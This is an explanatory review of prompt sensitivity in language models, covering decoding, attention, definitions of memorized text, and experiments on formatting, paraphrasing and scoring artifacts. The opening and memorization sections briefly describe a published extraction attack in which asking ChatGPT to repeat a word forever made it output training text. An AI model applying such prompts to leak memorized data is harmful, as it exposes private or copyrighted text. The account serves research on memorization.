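# Prompt sensitivity in language models: wording, framing, repetition and the extraction of training text

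## How a prompt becomes an output, and what memorized text is

A language model is a program that continues text. People use it by typing a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or the start of a document. The same question can get a different answer if someone changes the layout, rewords a sentence or adds a remark about what they already believe. This is called prompt sensitivity. The problem is usually a wrong answer, but sometimes the model outputs text that nobody asked for. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how a request to repeat one word forever made ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, print passages of its training text.

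### From text to the next token

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title whose 12 words become 27 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In the textbook's illustration, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 44% and by "the" with a probability of 33%. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so each token becomes part of the input for every later one. If the program picked "all", the most likely next token is "the", now at 77%.

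The rule for picking is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, set out the two usual ways of adjusting the draw. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens. Temperature, written T, makes the distribution flatter or sharper. It enters where the model's raw scores turn into probabilities:

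P(token) = e^(score/T) / (the sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens in the vocabulary)

At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution, and as T approaches zero the draw becomes greedy.

An invented example shows how this affects a reworded question. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2.0, "no" has 1.9, and every other token scores so low that it hardly matters. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 52% and 48%, and greedy decoding gives "yes". Rewording the question then lowers the score of "yes" to 1.7 and leaves "no" unchanged. The probabilities become about 45% and 55%, and the greedy answer flips to "no". With sampling at T = 1 the change would be hard to notice, since "yes" would come up about 45% of the time instead of 52%. At T = 0.1, which multiplies the gaps between scores by ten, "yes" would fall from about 73% to 12%.

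If the scores had started at 4.0 and 1.0, the same loss of 0.3 would have lowered the probability of "yes" from 95% to 94%, and the greedy answer would not have changed. So we can infer little from a flipped answer alone about how strongly the wording affected the model. The effect may have been small and the two answers nearly tied, and the number of flips in a test depends on how many questions have such near ties.

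In a longer output, one near-tie between tokens can change all the text that follows. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens exactly. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output diverged from the passage after that. With top-k sampling (k = 40), the model had a 16.2% probability of producing the whole 50-token continuation correctly.

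The scores depend on the preceding text through attention, the part of the network that carries information from one position to another. For each token the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the available tokens, turns the matches into weights, and passes on the weighted average of the values. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) gives the formula. With the current token included, as in standard implementations, and a constant scaling factor left out, the weight that token t puts on token s is:

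weight(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s) / (the sum of exp(q_t · k_r) over all r from 1 to t)

The sum stops at t because a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that later tokens do not exist yet when a model is generating, and that a mask imitates this during training by forcing their weights to zero. The order of a prompt therefore matters, because the network processes a passage without any information from a question that comes after it.

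The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so any weight on an added sentence reduces the weight left for the other tokens, even if the sentence is irrelevant to the task. The weights can be very uneven. Some positions, usually the first token, are "attention sinks" that receive far more weight than their content warrants. A real model repeats this operation many times, in parallel and in successive layers, so a single set of weights doesn't show the effect of changing a word.

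### Base models, chat models and the chat format

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which can already answer some questions because answers often follow questions in ordinary text. For example, after "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue that an answer comes next, the model is likely to predict "Charles" and then "Darwin".

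Developers make a chat model by training the base model further. According to Jurafsky and Martin, they start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict text made up of instructions and suitable responses. Next comes preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses to the same instruction and makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Current models then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A chat model answers as an assistant and declines some requests, and papers often call it "aligned". Nasr, Rando and colleagues deliberately don't define that word formally, because companies use it differently. They instead describe how an aligned model should behave, which includes not reciting its training text. It is unsurprising when a base model recites that text, because predicting it was the model's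 entire training objective, but after alignment reciting does not necessarily score best.

A chat product also adds text to what the user types. It starts with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that sets the role and tone, and it inserts markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a user asks for the capital of France, and the text that reaches the model opens with an instruction to be a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The user normally sees none of this added text and cannot control the markers. Two people who type the same question into two products have therefore given the models different prompts. The format also makes some experiments harder. A researcher can give a base model five words from the middle of a web page and see how it continues the text, whereas a chat model receives the same words as a message that calls for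 a reply.

Researchers who test models also add a prompt template, which is fixed wording and layout into which they insert each test question. One of Jurafsky and Martin's templates asks whether a review is positive or negative, offers the choices (P) and (N), and ends with the start of the assistant's reply, up to an opening parenthesis. That single character makes P or N much more likely to be the next token, so the answer is easy to score.

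### Three ways to change a prompt

Experimenters change prompts in different ways, and the results have to be judged differently. A change of format or a paraphrase, such as replacing a colon with a line break or "pick" with "choose", should not change the answer. If the question has one right answer and two such versions of the prompt produce different answers, at least one of those answers is wrong.

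Framing keeps the topic of a prompt but adds a premise, an opinion, a tone or some pressure. Some additions can make a different answer correct. If a user asks at what temperature water boils and adds that the kettle is on a high mountain, the correct answer is a lower temperature. If the user instead adds that they are quite sure water boils at 80 degrees at sea level, the answer should not change. An experiment on framing therefore has to determine both whether the answer changed and whether the addition justified the change.

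Framing can also push answers in a particular direction, which a count of changed answers does not show. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) varies only the instruction and keeps the model, test example, decoding rule and output format fixed. In one task, the model decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is left open by it, and the instruction is either neutral or emphasises one of these relations. The paper measures sensitivity as the share of examples that get different labels under different instructions. It measures direction as the rate of "contradiction" answers under the contradiction-oriented prompt minus the rate under the neutral one. Changes with no consistent direction raise the sensitivity measure but leave the direction measure near zero.

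Repetition adds length without new content. A prompt may contain the same question or claim several times, but a claim that appears three times is no better supported than one that appears once, unless the copies represent separate sources. A prompt may also ask the model to repeat something. If it asks the model to repeat a word forever, no output can complete the task, so the text ends only when it reaches a length limit or the model departs from the task.

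### Memorized text

Memorized text is training text that a model can output word for word. The standard definition of the kind that an outsider can get at comes from an earlier version of the ChatGPT study, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. A string x from the training set X is extractably memorized if an adversary without access to X can construct a prompt p such that

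Gen(p) = x

Gen is the generation routine, meaning the model together with the rule for picking tokens. It takes a prompt p and produces the text x. In practice, researchers accept any output that contains x.

Discoverable memorization uses the same equation but requires p to be the text that precedes x in the training data. The experimenter splits a training passage into a beginning p and a continuation x, gives the model p, and checks whether Gen(p) = x. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training text that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model receives "My phone number is" and its greedy output is that number, the number counts as discoverably memorized. The paper calls such text "extractable", a term that later work uses differently. The test requires the training data, so it suits developers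 and auditors better than attackers.

Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what anyone could extract. This is only roughly true, because the test's result depends on its settings. Carlini and colleagues ran it on a model with 6 billion parameters, using a sample deliberately weighted toward passages that occur many times in the training data. The model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of true context and 65% when given 450. The usual greedy test would also count the Pythia passage that greedy decoding got wrong at the 37th token as not memorized. But each attempt had a 16.2% chance of producing that passage, so a user would expect to see it after about six tries.

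Most of these studies require a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens, because short matches happen without memorization. Nasr and colleagues chose this length by comparing existing training data with news articles written after the data was collected. Excluding direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be conservative. Fifty tokens came to about 38 words in the ChatGPT study and about 25 words in Carlini and colleagues' data, because the ratio varies with the text and how a model splits it into tokens.

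A later experiment measured how often matches below that length are mistaken for memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training set, and 5,000 comparable passages from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue greedily. It matched the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was just predictable text. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single match, on text that turned out to be in the training data.

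A long match does not by itself show that a model memorized the text. Carlini and colleagues gave their test passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a similarly sized model trained on the passages. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. Nasr and colleagues therefore exclude such repetitive strings even when they meet the length requirement.

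The definition has another gap, because a prompt that contains x and says "repeat after me" satisfies Gen(p) = x for any x. Cooper and colleagues tried such prompts on 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the chat version of OLMo 2 reproduced both sets at equal rates. Output is evidence of memorization only if the passage was not already in the prompt.

Knowing a fact or imitating a style does not count as memorizing text. A model that states that Paris is the capital of France may have learned this from thousands of differently worded pages, and *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing any document that contains them. The strict criterion also excludes near copies with a few words changed, although *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) notes that some studies score such copies by edit distance. Verbatim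 counts therefore underestimate how much training text a model can reproduce in recognisable form.

Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter definition of extractable memorization. They ask how probable a passage is under the model compared with similar text from outside the training data, and then, separately, whether anyone could realistically obtain it. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. Under Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* were more probable than anything in a recent novel by the same author, which served as the comparison. Many of those passages were still too improbable for anyone ever to sample. With the true preceding text as the prompt and up to 100,000 attempts per passage, someone could obtain 12.3% of the book word for word.

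## Experiments that change only format or wording

The simplest test of prompt sensitivity puts the same questions into several prompt templates and compares the model's accuracy under each. Most of these experiments also put a few solved examples before each question (few-shot prompting) and keep the examples the same throughout. With greedy decoding, only the template differs between two runs, so it must have caused any difference in accuracy.

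### Measures of sensitivity

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced a measure called spread. If acc(p) is the accuracy under template p, and an experiment tries templates p_1 to p_n, then

spread = max acc(p_i) − min acc(p_i)

A model that scores 60% under its worst template and 75% under its best has a spread of 15 points. The spread ignores the templates in between and can only grow as researchers try more. Chance also inflates it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly under each of ten templates, independently. On a test of 100 questions, its best score would exceed its worst by about 14 points on average, and on 1,000 questions by about 4.5. In practice, a model gets mostly the same questions right under different templates, so the inflation is smaller, but part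 of the spread on a small test may still be due to chance.

The standard deviation across templates uses all of them:

SD = √( (1/n) · Σ (acc(p_i) − mean accuracy)² )

It can hide a single template that fails badly among many that work. Both measures are also computed from accuracy, so they miss differences in which questions two templates get right when the totals are the same.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, work from output probabilities instead. Let x_1 to x_N be versions of one prompt, y_j the model's response to version x_j, and L_j the number of tokens in that response. The sensitivity for this prompt is

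ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) · |log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) )|

Each term compares the probability of a response under another version of the prompt with its probability under the version that produced it. Dividing by L_j puts long and short responses on the same scale. The POSIX index is the average of ψ over all prompts in a dataset. In the earlier invented example, ψ is about 0.15 where the near-tied answer flipped from "yes" to "no", and below 0.02 where "yes" fell from 95% to 94%. The index therefore registers small shifts that leave the answer unchanged. It doesn't measure correctness, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with the same probability every time gets a perfect score of zero.

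A measure from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, works question by question. Let Y(p) be 1 if the model answers correctly under template p and 0 if it does not. For each question,

S = (the sum of |Y(p_i) − Y(p_j)| over all pairs of templates) / (the number of pairs)

The average of S over a dataset is the chance that the model gets a question right under one of two templates and wrong under the other. If a model answers a question correctly under 6 of 12 templates, S is 0.55, and under 11 of 12 it is 0.17. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat an average below 0.1 as robust. S also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

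### Separators, capitals and spaces

A layout such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" has features that carry no meaning, including the colons, the bars between fields, the capitals and the line breaks. Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that lists the values people usually use for each feature, then drew layouts from it at random without changing the instruction or the solved examples. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

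With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Later papers often quote the 76-point gap, though it is about ten times the median.

Sclar and colleagues found larger gaps when they tried more layouts. Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 evaluations per task, so they used a search that first tries layouts on small batches of questions and then concentrates on those likely to be best or worst. With 40,000 evaluations, they found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2-70B. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum 56.2, though the two models' answers were scored differently.

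Sometimes one small change had a large effect. In a task that asks whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25% if the four categories were equally common, so with the colons the model was systematically choosing wrong categories. Most single changes had much smaller effects. When the experimenters counted the most probable valid option as the answer, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by 5 points or more.

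Sclar and colleagues also made two single formatting changes in succession and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did about a third of the time, as it would if the three scores were randomly ordered. Someone trying to improve a layout one character at a time therefore has little to guide them.

Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points under another layout 14% of the time. In about three quarters of those reversals, both results were statistically significant.

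In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Scores varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. They could put any of the models they compared in first place by choosing the character.

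OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?", a spread of 45.6 points. Su and colleagues describe this as nearly three times the spread of the open models, but by their own figures it is between 1.6 and 2.5 times. GPT-4o's scores were much steadier across most separators than its spread suggests. They had a mean of 69.3% and a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

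### Rewording the instruction

Paraphrases are harder to control than punctuation because a new wording may also change the meaning. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite task instructions and then checked the results by hand. They kept 90% of the paraphrases for LMentry, a set of simple language tasks such as writing a word without a given letter, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning problems. That left about 240 paraphrases per task for LMentry and about 175 for BIG-bench Hard. Sixteen open models, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, answered up to 100 questions under each paraphrase, giving about 6.5 million answers. Human-written paraphrases for a third benchmark brought the total to 39 tasks, and a smaller experiment added four OpenAI models.

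The experiment mainly compared how models ranked under each paraphrase of a task. Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings for each task agreed. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and approaches 0 if they have nothing in common. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard, where the order of the models was fairly stable.

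Their most striking example is T0pp, an open model that ranked first on a BIG-bench Hard task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. But they chose that pair from the more than 15,000 possible pairs of 175 paraphrases because its two rankings disagreed most. Kendall's W is a better measure of how much a benchmark's ranking depends on its wording because it uses all the paraphrases.

Some one-word edits had large effects, and the direction depended on the model. In the instruction to write a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Changing "contain" to "have" in one template lowered Falcon-7B's accuracy from 81% to 19%. The accuracies for this task are all multiples of 1/26, so the test probably has one question for each letter, and Falcon-7B went from 21 correct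 answers to 5. That drop is too large to be chance, but a difference of 8 points on this test is only two answers.

Quotation marks had a similar effect on GPT-3.5. In a template that asked it to compare the length of two words and name the longer one, putting quotation marks around the words raised accuracy from 4% to 70%. In a template that asked which word had more letters, the quotation marks lowered accuracy from 55% to 24%. Guessing would score about 50%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 4%. The scoring program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines how much measured sensitivity comes from scoring.

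*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) tested which kinds of rewording matter by sorting paraphrases into 26 linguistic types, such as replaced words, altered grammar and changed modal verbs. Five open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Command R+, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 7B) each ran the original instruction and 26 rewritten ones on 200 examples from each of 120 tasks, a total of 3.24 million combinations of model, prompt and example.

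The typical effect was small, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. No family of changes stood out; vocabulary changes had a median gain of 1.26% and syntactic changes 1.19%. Particular combinations of model and task showed larger effects, often in opposite directions. For example, changes to word forms improved Command R+ by 23.6% on summarization and made Llama 3 8B 16.4% worse. Wahle and colleagues found no evidence that the successful paraphrases were closer to text in a large web corpus, which would have suggested that models do better with familiar phrasing.

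Some of the paraphrases changed more than the wording. One successful rewrite replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction that listed positive, negative and neutral as the allowed answers. A clearer instruction should improve results, so counting that improvement as sensitivity overstates the problem.

The stakes are higher in medicine, but the evidence is weaker. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Replacing medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", reduced the share of valid responses by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Rearranging or rephrasing sentences reduced it by 4.6 to 5.8 points.

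On 100 questions, those differences amount to about two to six responses. Alkaeed concludes that minor phrasing changes can produce harmful outputs, a much stronger claim than these figures support. He defines the main measure as the proportion of valid responses but discusses it as accuracy. The procedure for rewriting sentences could also substitute related medical concepts, which may change the correct answer to a clinical question.

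### Rewording one question at a time

People usually type a chat request as a single piece of text, without separating the instruction from the data it applies to, so the wording of the whole request can vary from person to person. For *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a benchmark of everyday tasks, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. They tested seven chat models on all eleven versions. Since such requests have no single right answer, GPT-4 Turbo compared each response with one of its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's response was better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

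Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 9.38% on its worst wordings and 54.86% on its best, a gap of 45.48 points. Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the results, so no single style of wording achieved either figure, and the gap isn't a spread in Sclar and colleagues' sense.

Choosing the best and worst wordings separately for each request can produce a huge gap even if no wording is better than any other. Suppose each response has a 30% chance of winning, by luck alone. With eleven wordings, 98% of requests would have at least one win and almost all would have at least one loss, so the gap between best and worst would be about 98 points. The measured gap shows that responses to equivalent requests vary in quality, at least according to the judge, but it does not show that bad phrasing lowers Llama-2-70B-chat's score by 45 points.

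The worst wording also tended to differ between models. The three Llama models shared the same worst paraphrase on only 2% of requests, and across all seven models the figure was close to zero. Kendall's W for the paraphrase rankings was 0.24, which Cao and colleagues class as weak agreement. Sclar and colleagues found that layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. A list of phrasings to avoid would therefore have to be specific to a model, and probably to a question.

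Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), estimated that across four models, 54% of the variability in results on individual examples came from the interaction between the template and the example. On some tasks the share was above 70%. The same template helps with some questions and hurts with others, and much of this cancels out in an average over the dataset, so two templates with the same average score can still give different answers to the same question.

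Zhuo and colleagues found that prompt sensitivity also depends on the task. They tested eight open models on commonsense questions, school science, competition mathematics and programming, with 12 prompts for each. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was robust on the commonsense questions but was the most sensitive model on mathematics. Three of the 12 prompts in each set added emotional encouragement, which is closer to framing than to neutral rewording. Sensitivity was lower where models gave the correct answer a higher probability, as expected if small prompt changes mostly flip answers that were nearly tied.

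In experiments by Zhuo and colleagues and by Chatterjee and colleagues, adding solved examples to the prompt reduced sensitivity, and most of the benefit came from the first example. A plausible reason is that an example shows the model what form the answer should take, so the wording of the instruction doesn't have to convey it.

### Larger and newer models

It would be reassuring if sensitivity disappeared as models grew. Comparisons within model families give a mixed picture.

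| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B, layout | Large spreads at every size |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-chat 7B, 13B and 70B, paraphrased requests | Standard deviation of 13.3, 16.3 and 15.6 points |
| Wahle and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, paraphrased instructions | Median gains of up to 5.5% for 8B and 2.8% for 70B |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen1.5 from 7B to 72B, 12 prompts | Similar sensitivity despite the difference in size |
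| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, separator, commonsense questions | Spread of 29.1 points for 8B and 40 for 70B |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing models from different families. Families differ in training data and methods as well as size, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size. Zhuo and colleagues report in their abstract that larger models are more robust. Llama 3 70B was the steadiest model they tested, but InternLM2-7B and Llama 3 8B came next, ahead of much larger models. Wahle and colleagues also describe smaller models as more sensitive, although scores varied most for Command R+, the largest of their five models at 104 billion parameters.

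The choice of measure may also explain part of the increase in the standard deviation of Llama-2-chat's win rate. Win rates near zero have little room to vary, and the average rose from 19.5% at 7B to 29.2% at 70B.

Solved examples may explain some of the rest. Zhuo and colleagues found that four Qwen1.5 models were about equally sensitive on commonsense questions without examples, and that the larger ones became less sensitive as the number of examples grew. Su and colleagues also provided examples and found no such advantage for Llama 3.1 70B, but they were changing the boundaries between the examples.

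Larger models have a clearer advantage in a different kind of test. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and swapped the order of the names. They also asked for each river's length separately to get the models' own numerical estimates. Order affected every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in the position it tended to choose. Models with 32 billion parameters followed their own estimates more when those estimates were reliable, while models with 7 or 8 billion did not. All the models used their estimates more when made to write out their reasoning.

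Newer models are not reliably less sensitive to prompt changes than older ones of similar size. On Chatterjee and colleagues' index, changes of template on MMLU gave Llama-2-7B a score of 1.12 and the newer Llama-3-8B a score of 1.11, meaning that the probability of a response typically changed by a factor of about three per token. The chat version of Llama-3-8B scored higher than the chat version of Llama-2-7B, at 1.05 compared with 0.81. Chat training didn't help consistently either, since it lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 1.12 to 0.81 but raised Mistral-7B's from 1.22 to 1.46.

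None of these experiments includes a frontier model released in 2026, and the best-known figures come from models that are now several generations old. The result for written-out reasoning gives some reason to expect that current reasoning models rely less on superficial cues, but it comes from one narrow task. GPT-4o's low score with a single separator shows that a model can have a high average and still fail badly with a particular format.

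### How often users meet a bad template

These experiments are good evidence that wording affects outputs. The same model answers the same questions, so differences in training or difficulty cannot explain the result. Random variation in decoding can explain it, unless the experimenters use greedy decoding or run each prompt several times. Zhuo and colleagues used greedy decoding, but Wahle and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, so some of their smallest differences may be noise.

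The experiments provide much less evidence about how often users get worse results because of their wording. That depends on which wordings people use, and a grammar of layouts or a set of machine-written paraphrases is not a sample of those. Few people would separate their examples with question marks. Researchers also identify the worst template in an experiment after seeing the scores, and a user has no particular reason to use it.

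Average results give a better idea of ordinary use, and they show a smaller effect. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the average win rate over all eleven wordings was between 6.1 points below and 2.5 points above the rate for the original wording, depending on the model. For Llama-2-70B-chat it was 3 points below, while the gap between the best and worst results was 45 points. The averages do not show the individual requests on which a change of phrase turned a good response into a poor one.

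A product may insert every user's request into the same template, so a bad template affects every request. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look for the best template and confirm its score on fresh questions. They recommend that researchers describing a model in general report its average score over many paraphrases. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, the open model Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average.

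## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring

Scoring errors may explain some of the stranger results in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5's score of 4% on comparing the length of two words. In September 2025, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity arises because scoring programs mark correct answers wrong when a template changes how the answers are written.

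### How a correct answer gets marked wrong

For multiple-choice questions, researchers often use likelihood scoring. A program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model never writes anything. This makes sense if the model would write the option next. But one template in the experiment asks the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction would put most of its probability on "I", and the relative probabilities of the options at that point may have little to do with which one it would go on to name.

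A program scores written answers by comparing them with a reference answer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, the usual score is F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. "Fifty years" scores 0.5 against the reference "50 years". If one template leads a model to write numbers as words and another leads it to use digits, its score changes even if its answers mean the same thing.

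Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a language model acting as a judge. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and decides whether the two answers match, which doesn't require solving the problem.

They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The six benchmarks were ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA (school science), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), NarrativeQA, MATH (competition problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered under 12 templates with greedy decoding, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge. The templates changed the instructions and layout but not the questions.

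### Results with a judge

The largest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its mean accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Most questions in this benchmark have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and the low score evidently didn't reflect Gemma-2's knowledge of science.

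Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates put the models in the same order. For two templates, let d be the difference between a model's two ranks and K the number of models. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The table gives the average over all 66 pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check by human markers.

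| Benchmark | ρ, automatic scoring | ρ, judge, same models | Same human verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare only the four open models. For all seven models, the judge's figures are higher, at 0.95 on ARC-Challenge and 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but much of that increase comes from ranking more models. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8 when there are four models, but only to 0.96 when there are seven. If the three commercial models had always taken the top three places on GPQA Diamond, the correlation of 0.50 among the open models would have become 0.91 without any of them being ranked more consistently. The order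 of the small models on that benchmark still depends a good deal on the template. They may score so close together on such hard questions that a few changed answers are enough to reorder them.

On MATH, the automatic scoring was as stable as the judge's. The scoring program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so it accepts a correct answer in many forms. This supports the main argument, because careful rules removed the problem without a judge.

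Older models showed the same effect. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56%. We would expect both changes if the automatic scoring had marked correct answers wrong under some templates. Scoring therefore probably inflated some of the large gaps that Sclar and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 models. We don't know by how much, because Hua and colleagues used different layouts and tasks and did not rescore the outputs from Sclar and colleagues.

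Likelihood scoring can also understate sensitivity. Sadrieh points out that the correct option only has to stay slightly more probable than the others. A template could therefore change what the model writes, or stop it from following the instruction, without changing the score.

Whether a correct answer in the wrong form counts as a failure also depends on how it will be used. A person can understand "Fifty years", but software that expects a number may stop working. The judge's scores are a better guide to how often a model's answers are correct, while strict matching may better suit a developer whose program reads the output.

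### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the judge, three students marked 3,600 answers. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with each other.

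These human verdicts are also the best evidence in the paper that wording still matters. The verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions overall and 52% of GPQA Diamond questions. On the rest, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, although Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. With 50 questions per benchmark, the GPQA Diamond figure could be off by about 14 points either way.

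A single dissenting template is enough to make a question count as inconsistent, so the 27% overstates how often a switch from one template to another changes the verdict. The paper's figures imply a range for that rate. If every inconsistent question had just one dissenting template, 11 of its 66 pairs of templates would disagree, which gives 4.5% of verdicts overall and 8% for GPQA Diamond. An upper limit comes from Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement across all 12 templates. If p is the share of correct answers, then

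disagreement between two templates = (1 − kappa) · 2p(1 − p)

The second factor cannot exceed one half, so the disagreement is at most about 9% overall (kappa 0.81) and 16% on GPQA Diamond (kappa 0.67). By Zhuo and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, the models are robust overall but might not be on GPQA Diamond, the hardest benchmark.

Agreement can also be high because a model consistently gets questions wrong. This probably explains much of the 88% agreement on SimpleQA, where the students marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers. In a separate test, the model answered only 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

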